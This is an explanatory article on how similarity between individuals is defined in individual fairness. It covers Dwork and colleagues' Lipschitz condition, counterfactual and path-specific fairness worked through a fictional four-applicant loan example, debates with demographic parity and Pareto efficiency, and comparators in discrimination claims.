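# Causal and learned notions of similarity between individuals in individual fairness

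## Individual fairness and the problem of choosing a similarity metric

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for a given task receive similar decisions. It is part of algorithmic fairness, the study of how lenders, employers, courts and hospitals can use statistical predictions without wrongful discrimination. Most work in that field concerns group fairness, which compares approval rates or error rates between groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions must not discriminate. Individual fairness instead compares pairs of people. To apply it, someone has to decide how similar any two people are, usually by choosing a similarity metric, a function that gives each pair a distance that is small when a decision-maker should treat them alike.

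The idea that like cases deserve like treatment goes back to Aristotle. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave it a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which appeared at a computer science conference in 2012 and is usually cited with that date. They started from a newspaper report that a tracking network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Dwork and colleagues objected to policing such systems through statistical parity, which requires that each group receive each outcome in the same proportion, because a firm can satisfy it and still treat individuals badly. For example, a firm can interview the right number of minority candidates, deliberately pick the weaker ones, and later cite their poor results as a reason to stop hiring from that group.

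### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues call a classifier M fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M takes a person and returns a probability for each possible decision. A lender's M might give one applicant a 0.7 chance of approval and a 0.3 chance of refusal, and the decision is then drawn at random with those probabilities. The function d is the similarity metric, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The inequality, called a Lipschitz condition, therefore caps the difference in how two people are treated at the difference between them, as measured by d.

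If the classifier gave strict yes-or-no decisions instead of drawing them at random, the fairness condition would be very rigid. Under the simplest choice of D, two definite decisions are either identical (D = 0) or opposite (D = 1), so any two people less than 1 apart would have to receive the same decision. In a chain of applicants, each less than 1 from the next, everyone would then have to receive the same decision. Random decisions allow the probability of a yes to change gradually along the chain.

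Dwork and colleagues consider two versions of D. The first is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the difference between the two people's approval probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 give a distance of 0.1. This distance never exceeds 1, so d must be scaled to put very different people about 1 apart. The second version is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any outcome. It has no upper limit, so a large d loosens the constraint and d needs no ceiling.

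The distance d only has to be nonnegative, symmetric, and zero between a person and themselves. Two different people may also be at distance zero, in which case M must give them identical probabilities.

A classifier M that gives everybody the same probabilities always satisfies the inequality, because the left side is zero for every pair and d is never negative. A bank that refuses every applicant or approves every applicant is therefore fair in this sense. Dwork and colleagues choose among the classifiers that satisfy the inequality by finding one with the lowest expected loss, using a loss function that specifies how bad each decision about each person is for the firm. For both versions of D, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

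The firm supplies the loss function and is free to pursue its own interests through it. Everything that restrains the firm comes from d.

### What the authors said about the metric

Dwork and colleagues assumed that the metric would already exist when the classifier's designer began work. Ideally, they wrote, it expresses ground truth about who is similar for the task. If ground truth is unavailable, it may be the best approximation on which society agrees. They wanted the metric to be public and "open to discussion and continual refinement", and they expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, rather than the firm writing its own.

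They also conceded that justifying the availability of such a metric was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They replied that institutions already use metrics without calling them that. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and colleges combine grades with test results. They noted in passing, though, that a credit score is a special case because it is a single number that people readily take as a measure of quality, and a metric that draws on several attributes can't be read that way.

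Dwork and colleagues made two remarks that anticipate much of the later research. First, they thought that existing machine learning techniques could help construct distances between members of the same group, but that comparing people from different groups might require human insight and domain knowledge. Second, they discussed affirmative action. If unequal access to resources has left one group's potential undeveloped, a metric based on present achievement will misplace its members. It may then be more appropriate to treat one of the strongest members of the disadvantaged group as similar to one of the strongest members of the other group, even when their recorded achievements differ. Dwork and colleagues present this as an adjustment to the metric. Their mathematics works equally well with or without it, so the inequality cannot be used to decide whether the adjustment is right.

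They had in mind a hand-specified metric, meaning that a person or body directly chooses its features, weights and scale. Such metrics have proved hard to obtain. Choosing one requires deep knowledge of the particular use, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) still describe the lack of a metric as the bottleneck that has prevented widespread adoption. They add that learning a metric from observed data is an ill-posed problem unless something further specifies what similarity means.

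Fairness metrics relevant to clinical prediction models are mostly group measures. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) counted 63 metrics in the literature, 61 of which were group measures. Their search left out causal measures that depend on counterfactual predictions, so the count somewhat understates the interest in individuals.

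### Making a suspect rule pass

A badly chosen d can make the requirement trivial to satisfy. Räz (2023) proved this for a simple case in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. The case uses the discrete metric, which puts two people at distance 0 if their records are identical and at distance 1 otherwise. If the records are rich enough to distinguish everybody, for instance because they include a fingerprint, a photograph of the face or a DNA sequence, any two different people are at distance 1. If D also never exceeds 1, as with total variation, every classifier satisfies the inequality.

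Suppose a lender approves every applicant from one group and refuses every applicant from the other. Under the discrete metric, the lender satisfies individual fairness, because for any two applicants from different groups, the distance D between their outcomes and the distance d between the applicants are both 1. A metric that puts everyone at distance zero instead forces the lender to give all applicants the same probabilities, including those who clearly cannot repay. Räz argues that other metrics can also allow the first lender's policy, depending on how much weight they give to the features that distinguish individuals.

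A fair reply to the fingerprint case is that nobody would accept such a metric if it were public, which was the reason for wanting publicity. This reply is weaker against another of Räz's results, in which someone manipulates the scores without changing the metric. The Lipschitz condition limits only how far apart people's scores may be, so anyone can move scores closer together without violating it.

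An employer scores two groups of 100 job applicants. In each group, 30 people score above 0.5. Another 50 people in the first group and 10 in the second score exactly 0.45, and everyone else scores below 0.4. The employer then lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, and every higher score by 0.1. No two people's scores are further apart than before, so if the old scores were individually fair, the new ones are too. But the first group's average falls by 0.055 and the second group's by 0.035. Räz proves a general result: if one group is over-represented in the range where scores are made equal, and equal shares of both groups lie above that range, the over-represented group loses at least as much on average. Reversing the order of scores within the range instead also preserves individual fairness, and it doubles the difference between the groups' average losses.

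Even a metric chosen in good faith and with an obvious rationale may protect a group poorly. Dwork and colleagues give an example from lending. Suppose a minority makes up 100 people in a population of 1,000, and the metric splits the population into two clusters by something close to credit score. People within a cluster are near one another and far from the other cluster. The low-score cluster holds 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority. It seems reasonable for a lender to show this cluster worse loan terms than the high-score cluster. A lender hostile to the minority could replace the worse offer with an insulting message, which would drive away 90 per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the majority. The Lipschitz condition would still hold, because everyone in the low-score cluster would see the same message. Dwork and colleagues respond with a modified procedure that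 imposes statistical parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between the groups. Räz likewise recommends combining individual with group fairness.

The choice of metric can affect measured fairness even when nobody chooses it in bad faith. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), a framework for systems that learn a sequence of decisions by trial and error, includes a test in which only the distance function changes. In a hiring task, the measured individual fairness hardly changed. In a fraud detection task, one of the distances, Bray–Curtis, gave a different result from the rest. The effect of the distance function thus depends on the application, and a user cannot assume in advance that the choice is harmless.

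### Causal models and counterfactuals

Researchers have responded by looking for a principled way to define similarity. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) lists learned, causal and representation-based notions as the recent alternatives to a metric set by hand. Counterfactuals have drawn the most attention. *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare* (Anderson and Visweswaran) reviews 32 articles on individual fairness from 2013 to 2024, of which ten based similarity on counterfactuals and six learned a distance from data. The causal proposals share a few terms, which an example about exams can introduce.

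A structural causal model is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. For a pupil's exam score, the equation might be

score = 40 + 5 × hours + U,

where "hours" is weekly study time and the noise term U stands for whatever else affects the score, such as talent or a bad night's sleep. The equation has a direction. More study raises the score, but a clerk who mistypes the score does not change how long the pupil studied. A causal graph keeps the direction and drops the arithmetic: it is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, here from hours to score.

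An intervention sets a variable from outside. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, defines it as replacing the variable's equation with a fixed value. If a school makes every pupil study for six hours, their former reasons for studying more or less no longer affect their hours, and all arrows into "hours" disappear from the causal graph.

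Making pupils study for six hours differs from observing which pupils already do, since those pupils may be unusual in other ways. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* describes Pearl's three levels of causal question: what one expects after seeing a value, what would happen if one set it, and what would have happened in a particular case if the value had been different. Answering the second and third requires knowledge of the mechanism that produced the data, as well as the data themselves.

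The third kind of question is counterfactual. For example, if a pupil studied for four hours and scored 65, what would she have scored had she studied for six? Kusner and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps.

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the noise term. Four hours account for 40 + 20 = 60 points, so U = 5.
2. Action: intervene on the cause, setting hours to 6.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same noise term, which gives 40 + 30 + 5 = 75.

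If U averages zero, pupils with six hours would score 70 on average, but this pupil would score 75 because the calculation keeps her own value of U.

Abduction sometimes yields only a range for U. If the school had recorded only that she passed, with a pass mark of 60, we would know from her four hours of study only that U was at least 0. She would have needed a U of at least 10 to pass on two hours, so we could give only a probability that she would have passed. Kusner and colleagues apply the same steps to a protected attribute. Their criterion, counterfactual fairness, compares the predictions for a person with those for the version of that person that the causal model produces when the attribute is changed.

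All this assumes that the equations are right. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. *Do-calculus enables estimation of causal effects in partially observed biomolecular pathways*, a biology paper, calls a causal question identifiable when all models that fit the same graph and the same data imply the same answer.

The exam example can fail that test. Suppose motivation determines how long pupils study and also raises their scores directly, while studying has no effect on scores. Let hours equal motivation, and let score = 40 + 5 × motivation + U. The records of hours and scores would look the same as before, but making the pupil study for six hours would leave her score at 65, instead of the 75 given by the first model. Motivation is an unmeasured confounder, a hidden common cause of two variables that the first model assumes have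 none. Unless the analyst can rule out such a confounder, the records do not determine what she would have scored.

### Four loan applicants

A small fictional case makes it possible to compare the various notions of similarity on the same people. A lender sees two figures for each applicant, salary and savings, both in thousands. The variable A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The figures arise from this structural causal model:

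salary = 50 − 10A + U1

savings = 0.3 × salary − 2A + U2

The causal graph has arrows from A to salary, from A to savings and from salary to savings. Membership of the disadvantaged group lowers salary by 10. It lowers savings by 5, of which 2 is a direct effect and 3 comes from having a smaller salary to save from.

Ana belongs to the disadvantaged group, while Ben, Dan and Carl do not. The simplest hand-specified metric is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in salary and savings. Ana and Carl differ by 10 in salary and 5 in savings, so the distance between them is the square root of 125, about 11.2.

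| Applicant | A | Salary | Savings | Distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 40 | 10 | – |
| Ben | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Carl | 0 | 50 | 15 | about 11.2 |

The lender needs to rescale these distances before applying the Lipschitz condition with total variation. Approval probabilities can differ by at most 1, so raw distances of 2 and 11.2 would permit any treatment of Dan and Carl. Suppose the lender divides all distances by 20 and approves Ana with probability 0.6. Ben's probability must then be exactly 0.6, Dan's can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and Carl's can be anything from about 0.04 to 1. Dividing by 100 instead would limit Carl's probability to between about 0.49 and 0.71. The order of the applicants by distance from Ana is the same in both cases, but the choice of scale determines whether the lender may treat Carl very differently from her.

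The weight given to each feature also matters. The Mahalanobis distance, a common generalisation of Euclidean distance, can weight features differently and let differences in one feature offset differences in another. Olson and colleagues point out that learning such a distance amounts to learning new coordinates and measuring Euclidean distance in them. This is the simplest example of a learned representation, which is a vector that a trained model computes from a person's data and that can be compared with other people's vectors by distance. More complex models, such as neural networks, compute the vector less transparently.

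If training produced a representation with the single coordinate salary − 2 × savings, Ana, Ben and Carl would all have the value 20 and Dan would have 16. Carl, who is furthest from Ana in the table, would then be at distance zero from her.

Ben and Ana have the same salary and savings, so any metric that uses only those two figures puts them at distance zero, however it is weighted or trained. To separate them, a metric has to take account of A or of the process that produced the figures.

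A loan officer who saw only the two figures would say that Ben is the most like Ana of the three men. But Ana earns 40 in a group whose pay the first equation lowers by 10, while Ben earns the same salary without that deduction. Someone who thinks the deduction should not count against her has a reason to compare her with someone other than Ben, perhaps Dan or even Carl.

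## Comparing a person with a counterfactual version of themselves

Counterfactual fairness compares Ana with herself as she would have been outside the disadvantaged group. The causal model determines what her salary and savings would then have been, so people judge similarity when they build the model rather than by comparing her directly with other applicants.

### Finding Ana's twin

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every record x and every value a of the protected attribute,

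P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. X stands for the rest of the person's record and U for the noise terms. The notation A←a′ means that one sets A to a′ and runs the equations again. Both sides start from what actually happened, X = x and A = a, because abduction infers the noise terms from it. The left side gives the predictions for the person as they are. The right side gives those for their counterfactual twin, the version of the person that the model yields when A changes and the noise terms stay the same.

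For Ana, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Abduction: her salary gives 40 = 50 − 10 + U1, so U1 = 0. Her savings give 10 = 0.3 × 40 − 2 + U2, so U2 = 0.
2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: salary = 50 + 0 = 50, and savings = 0.3 × 50 + 0 = 15.

These are Carl's figures. A lender who knows only an applicant's group, salary and savings cannot tell Ana's twin from Carl, so the lender must approve Ana and Carl with the same probability. Ben, whose figures match Ana's, has U1 = −10 and U2 = −2. His twin in the disadvantaged group would earn 30 and have savings of 5.

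The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from non-descendants of the protected attribute A, the variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches. Kusner and colleagues prove this from the three steps. Changing A alters only the variables downstream of it and does not change the noise terms inferred by abduction. A non-descendant therefore has the same value for the person and the twin or, if the record leaves that value uncertain, the same distribution. A predictor that uses only non-descendants thus makes the same predictions for both.

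Noise terms are also non-descendants of A, and the lender can calculate them. In the loan model, salary + 10A always equals 50 + U1, and savings + 5A equals 15 + 0.3 × U1 + U2. A lender who scores applicants on these adjusted figures treats Ana as having a salary of 50 and savings of 15, the same as Carl. The lender has to know who belongs to the group to make these adjustments. Deleting A from the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, would leave the deductions in place and treat Ana the same as Ben.

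Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer who predicts accidents from colour alone overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race removes the overcharge, because the weight on race cancels the part of the colour preference that race explains.

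A predictor may also use descendants of A if their dependence on A cancels out. In the learned coordinate salary − 2 × savings, the group's losses of salary and savings cancel, so a lender who used it would satisfy counterfactual fairness. That lender would also score applicants lower for having more savings, which the definition allows because it sets no condition on how good a predictor is.

The definition is also a condition on probabilities, which matters when the record does not reveal the noise terms exactly. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) constructs an extreme case. Half of all people are charming, whatever their height, and nobody can observe charm. A predictor forecasts success for short people who are charming and for tall people who are not. Everyone has a one-half chance of a favourable forecast and would have the same chance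 at the other height, so the definition holds, even though a change of height would reverse every forecast. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the two predictions to match, but preferred the weaker one as more elegant. The two versions coincide for predictors that are fixed functions of the noise terms and non-descendants, which are the kind they build. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the noise terms can be recovered exactly, as in Ana's case, the definition holds only if a person and their twin receive the same prediction.

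### What this adds to individual fairness

Kusner and colleagues saw the open choice of metric in individual fairness as a strength, because it makes the idea general, and a weakness, because it gives no unified way to define similarity. They connect individual fairness to counterfactual fairness by considering a prediction that is a fixed function of some set of variables W. Two people with the same W can then be counted as similar and treated equally. If W contains only non-descendants of A, the prediction is also counterfactually fair. In the loan example, W can be the pair of noise terms, which is (0, 0) for both Ana and Carl.

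This puts Ana and Carl at distance zero but does not determine any other distance. Dan's noise terms are (−10, 0) and Ben's are (−10, −2). A lender could approve Ana, Carl and Ben but refuse Dan, who has the same salary as Ben and more savings, without violating counterfactual fairness, because the definition only compares people with the same noise terms. The Lipschitz condition also compares people whose noise terms differ, but it requires a distance between (0, 0) and (−10, 0). The causal model does not provide that distance, so someone still has to decide how much a shortfall of 10 in salary matters.

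Any metric based only on salary and savings treats Ana and Ben as identical, but a lender who uses the adjusted figures gives them different scores. Kusner and colleagues regard the different scores as correct, because comparing two people who happen to have the same salary and savings does not measure how group membership affected either one. For the same reason, they reject a weaker requirement that only the average prediction stay the same when everyone's attribute changes. A lender could meet that requirement by discriminating strongly against half of the group and strongly in favour of the other half.

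### Three levels of assumptions, and the law school experiment

A lender rarely has the equations. Kusner and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of causal assumption, each stronger than the one before.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that do not descend from the protected attribute. This requires knowing which variables are downstream, but no equations. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) use this approach in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* to check an existing classifier. In their example, a married man has a 0.60 chance of a loan, and the question is whether he would have the same chance if divorced. Their graph makes income and work experience depend on marital status, so they drop both and check whether the classifier still gives 0.60 on the remaining features. This approach may leave few features to use. In the loan example with salary and savings,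 it leaves none, since both descend from the protected attribute.

At Level 2, the analyst assumes that an unobserved variable, such as a student's knowledge, influences the recorded ones, and estimates its likely values for each person. At Level 3, every recorded variable is a fixed function of its causes plus a noise term, as in the loan model, so the analyst can calculate the noise terms by subtraction, which extracts the most information from the record.

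Kusner and colleagues tried the levels on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from an entrance exam score and earlier college grades, without bias by race or sex. They believed that race and sex affected all of these scores, so they could use none of them as predictors at Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge was independent of race and sex and influenced all three scores. For Level 3, they predicted the exam score and college grades from race and sex, then used the differences between the actual and predicted values. They fitted each model on 80 per cent of the students and tested it on the rest. Rosenblatt and Witter later repeated the comparison. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error.

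| Predictor | Kusner and colleagues | Rosenblatt and Witter |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | 0.918 | 0.908 |

In the original experiment, the two fair predictors had errors about 6 and 5 per cent larger than the predictor that used all features. The experiment did not establish that they were fair to the actual students. To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true, generated artificial students from it, changed the students' race or sex within the model, and checked whether the predictions shifted. Predictions that used all features shifted after every change except a change of sex, which had only a weak effect in the fitted model. Predictions made without race and sex also shifted, but less. Kusner and colleagues defend this procedure by arguing that researchers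 normally assess causal methods on simulated data, since nobody can observe the counterfactual students.

Rosenblatt and Witter used real data to test Level 3's assumption that the leftover parts of the scores are independent of race and sex. They compared these parts across four groups defined by race and sex. For the entrance exam, differences as large as those they found would arise by chance about three times in 10¹⁸ if the groups had the same distribution. The estimated knowledge variable at Level 2 showed no such difference. So the Level 3 model is wrong for these students and produces the wrong twins. Passing this test would not show that a model is correct, because many sets of equations fit the same data and imply different twins.

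Even with the right model, a fair prediction loses some accuracy unless the protected attribute makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same noise terms. Zhou and colleagues calculated the minimum loss, assuming that the noise terms can be recovered and are independent of the protected attribute. The most accurate fair prediction averages the best unrestricted predictions for the person and the twin, weighted by each group's share of the population. Suppose the best forecasts of repayment are 0.6 for Ana and 0.8 for Carl, and a fifth of applicants belong to her group. Both then receive 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76.

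In this example Ana's forecast is too high, because she actually has less money than Carl. Kusner and colleagues accept that banks may find it unfair to lend at rates that do not match the chances of repayment, but they suggest that such lending could reduce the underlying disadvantage over time. Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers behind the original proposal, asks in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) whether a loan helps a borrower if the risk of failure is real. He suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could spread that risk, so that it does not fall mainly on the applicant. This is a reasonable answer for a government, but a lender acting alone would still have to decide whether to give Ana a loan that she is less likely than Carl to repay.

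### Letting some effects count

Counterfactual fairness requires that the protected attribute have no effect on the decision, which is sometimes too strict. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) reports that the university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 34 per cent of female applicants, but that the rates within departments were about the same. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If sex influences the choice of department and the department influences admission, then sex affects admission, which violates counterfactual fairness. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own may still consider the admissions fair.

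Path-specific fairness allows the protected attribute to affect the decision along some chains of arrows and forbids it along others. In *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as certain path-specific effects and propose limiting the size of the forbidden effect while fitting the model. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), Chiappa and Gillam object that this method averages over every variable downstream of a forbidden link, and so discards what those variables reveal about the individual. They raise a similar objection to the method of Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), which sets the model's coefficients so that the forbidden effect cancels. In a simple linear case, this method cancels the affected variable's whole contribution.

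Chiappa and Gillam's own method corrects the person's record by inferring the noise terms as before, then rerunning the equations with A set to a baseline value on the forbidden links only. Suppose the lender may count the salary gap but not the direct effect of group membership on savings. Ana's salary stays at 50 − 10 + 0 = 40. Her savings become 0.3 × 40 + 0 = 12, without the deduction of 2. These figures match Dan's, so he is now her twin.

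The other choices produce different counterfactual twins. In every row of the table, the lender may not use group membership itself as a reason for the decision.

| What the lender may count | Salary of Ana's twin | Savings of Ana's twin | Matching applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary gap and direct effect on savings | 40 | 10 | Ben |
| Salary gap only | 40 | 12 | Dan |
| Direct effect on savings only | 50 | 13 | None |
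| Neither | 50 | 15 | Carl |

All four rows use the same equations and data. Many people would want the lender to disregard the salary gap if employers underpay the group, but some of them would let it count if the group's members more often choose shorter hours. Either history could produce the deduction of 10 in the salary equation, so even a perfectly known causal model would not settle which row to use. Nabi and Shpitser correctly call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue", but it is also a moral choice. A lender who picks the second row takes the position that Ana should bear the consequences of her group's lower pay.

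Dan is also a less natural comparison for Ana than Carl is. Carl's record is what the model implies hers would be if she had not belonged to the group. Dan's record combines the salary she has as a member with the savings she would have on that salary if she were not a member. Makhlouf and colleagues describe such nested counterfactuals as involving several worlds at once. No single change to Ana's life would produce Dan's record, so it is harder to explain to her why he is the right person to compare her with.

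*Counterfactual Fairness* sketches its own version, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) returns to it. The method is still to extract fair latent variables from the record, treat the permitted variables as fair inputs, and fit any predictor to the result.

In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026) leave the choice of paths to an explicit policy. They consider a bank, an employer and a credit bureau that train a lending model together without pooling their records. The policy sorts the features into non-descendants of the protected attribute, permitted mediators (downstream features that the policy accepts) and forbidden proxies. To help with this sorting, each institution tests whether a blurred summary of the protected attribute improves its predictions of its own features. Wasif and colleagues stress that this screening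 does not identify causes and that their method enforces a policy but does not choose it.

If the policy permits salary, Chiappa and Gillam leave Ana's salary at 40 and let it lower her chances, whereas Wasif and colleagues change it to a value plausible for the other group. They also hold the non-descendants fixed, suppress the proxies, and penalise the model during training if its prediction changes. On three datasets from credit, healthcare and criminal justice, they report up to 98 per cent fewer changed decisions than strong alternatives, with equal or better accuracy. They count changes between real records and constructed ones, so the reduction is only as meaningful as the constructed records and the policy behind them.

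### Whether the criterion reduces to statistical parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" the same as demographic parity. Demographic parity is another name for statistical parity, which Dwork and colleagues criticised as too weak to protect individuals. If Rosenblatt and Witter are right, the causal modelling is unnecessary.

The first half of their argument starts from a counterfactually fair predictor whose latent variables are independent of the protected attribute. Changing a person's group does not change their distribution of predictions, and the latent variables have the same distribution in every group, so averaging over people gives every group the same distribution of predictions. In the loan example, the adjusted figures 50 + U1 and 15 + 0.3 × U1 + U2 do not involve A. If the noise terms are independent of A, the same share of both groups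 will pass any cut-off on these figures.

This half is correct for simple models. Kusner and colleagues had proved a version of it, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for models of the Berkeley case without confounding. In those models, a counterfactually fair university would have to admit men and women at the same overall rate, whatever departments they chose. Silva accepts the implication for the basic case but points out that it can fail when other variables are associated with both the protected attribute and the prediction, and that it does not hold for path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness.

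In the second half, Rosenblatt and Witter claim that anyone can turn a predictor with statistical parity into a counterfactually fair one. They take the predictor's output, declare it to be the latent variable, and define a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. Parity makes the variable independent of the group, and a change of group does not affect it, so the new predictor meets the definition of counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that the new variable is only a mathematical construct. Calling a lender's score a "latent variable" does not make it a cause of anyone's salary, or show what the score would have been had the applicant belonged to another group. Rosenblatt and Witter say that their result applies when one may choose one's own causal model. That freedom makes the requirement meaningless, much as a free choice of metric does for the Lipschitz condition.

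With the causal model fixed, a lender could satisfy statistical parity but violate counterfactual fairness by approving the better-off half of one group and the worse-off half of the other. The approval rates would match, but many people would receive the opposite decision from their counterfactual versions.

Silva's counterexample is subtler, because it uses a predictor that looks reasonable, one that scores people by their standing within their own group. Suppose belonging to a group lowers some people's salaries more than others'. Eva earns 40 and would have earned 60 outside the group, while Fay earns 45 and would have earned 46. A lender who approves the better-paid half of each group satisfies statistical parity. But Fay ranks above Eva within the group and would rank below her outside it, so the lender may refuse Eva and approve her counterfactual twin. Scores based on standing within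 a group are counterfactually fair only if everyone would keep the same standing in the other group, and nobody can observe one person's salary in both groups.

Counterfactual fairness is therefore stronger than statistical parity in the basic case, but only because of its assumptions about individual twins. An analyst who does not trust those assumptions has little reason to prefer it. Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments support this view. Their simplest alternative gives each law student the same rank in the whole population as they hold within their own group. It had an error of 0.921, against 0.936 for Level 2, and equalised the groups' predictions without a causal model. It also preserved the order of students within each group, whereas the causal methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Silva replies that such reordering is to be expected in data this noisy, where even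 an ordinary regression ranks students very differently from their true grades.

### Whether causal criteria leave everyone worse off

Another objection applies even if we accept the idea of counterfactual twins, and concerns what happens when an institution treats them alike. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) considers a college that can admit a limited share of its applicants. The people who judge its policy all want more graduates and, to varying degrees, more students from an under-represented group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy within the same limit that all of them prefer.

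*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants and their counterfactual records, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. This includes counterfactual fairness, the special case in which all paths are forbidden. An efficient policy admits everyone above a cut-off in expected benefit, with a separate cut-off for each group. A causal criterion makes the treatment of one group depend on that of the other, and the resulting policy is efficient only for unusual distributions. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each causally constrained policy plotted produced fewer graduates and less diversity than an available alternative.

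In that simulation, counterfactual fairness reduced admissions to a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance, whatever their test scores. The twins of the applicants with the highest probability of admission must have the same probability on average, and since nobody has a higher one, every possible twin must have exactly that probability. If a twin could have any test score, these possible twins include everyone in the other group. The twins of everyone else in the first group also lie in that other group, so they too must have the same probability. If the record also contained age, and race did not affect age, the college could vary admission by age but by nothing else.

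This result does not apply to the lender in the running example, where membership of the group lowers everyone's figures by the same amounts, so each applicant has only one possible twin. Ana's probability has to match Carl's, but it can differ from Ben's and Dan's. The lender could, for instance, require a salary of 45 from applicants outside the group and 35 from those inside it. Nilforoshan and colleagues recognise this exception for constant effects but think it is rare in practice, because the effects of race on test scores probably differ from person to person. That seems right, and it means the example makes counterfactual fairness look better than it usually would. When effects vary and the record is incomplete, an applicant has many possible twins, and the requirement to match them all on average is much more restrictive.

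The theorem concerns people who judge a policy by its total numbers of graduates and minority students, so "worse for everyone" would still overstate it. An applicant with a low score loses when a cut-off replaces a lottery, because only the lottery gives them a chance. The theorem also leaves out anyone who thinks that treating a person like their twin matters in itself and would accept somewhat fewer graduates for it. Such a person may think the simulated lottery gives up too many graduates, but the proof does not show that their view is mistaken.

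Silva's note does not discuss this theorem, but it contains a partial reply. Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that goes into a prediction, and says that anyone who expects it to deliver Pareto-optimal allocations has misunderstood it. An institution can pursue other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. A lender might first screen out extreme risks using applicants' actual circumstances, then rank the rest by counterfactually fair scores. This would avoid some of the losses that Nilforoshan and colleagues describe. But if Ana's actual salary puts her just below the screening threshold, the lender will refuse her and approve Carl, even though their fair scores are identical.

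## Finding a counterpart in the other group

A person who alleges discrimination usually has to point to a comparator, a real or constructed person who fared better. A counterfactual twin can serve as a comparator, but a lender's files contain only actual applicants. Several methods therefore search the files for real people who resemble the complainant or the twin, or construct a counterpart from the other group's records.

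### Two kinds of comparator

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, divide comparators into two kinds. Let x be a person's features apart from the protected attribute, a the person's group, and d a distance between sets of features. For a complainant i, a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator is a person j from the other group with

d(x_i, x_j) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Ideally the two have identical features and differ only in their group.

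A *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes made") comparator allows for the effect of group membership on the features. One way to find such a person is to calculate g(x_i, a_i), the features that i would have had in the other group, and then look there for a person j with

d(g(x_i, a_i), x_j) ≤ ε.

If group membership has no effect on the features, g changes nothing and the two definitions pick out the same people.

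Álvarez and Ruggieri give the example of a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It denies tenure to Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, so Clara has no case if Mike is her comparator. But Clara is a mother, and there is evidence that parenthood takes more research time from women than from men. If she would have published six more papers had she not been a mother, her comparator is Vincent, who has 18 papers and recently received tenure, and her claim succeeds.

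The university applied the same rule to all three. Clara's claim depends on the figure of six papers, which someone has to estimate. If the true figure were three, her comparator would be a man with 15 papers, who might not have received tenure.

In the loan example, Ben is Ana's *ceteris paribus* comparator because he has the same salary and savings as Ana but belongs to the other group. Her *mutatis mutandis* comparator is Carl if g removes all the effects of group membership, and Dan if the lender may count the salary gap. As with path-specific fairness, someone has to choose which effects to remove.

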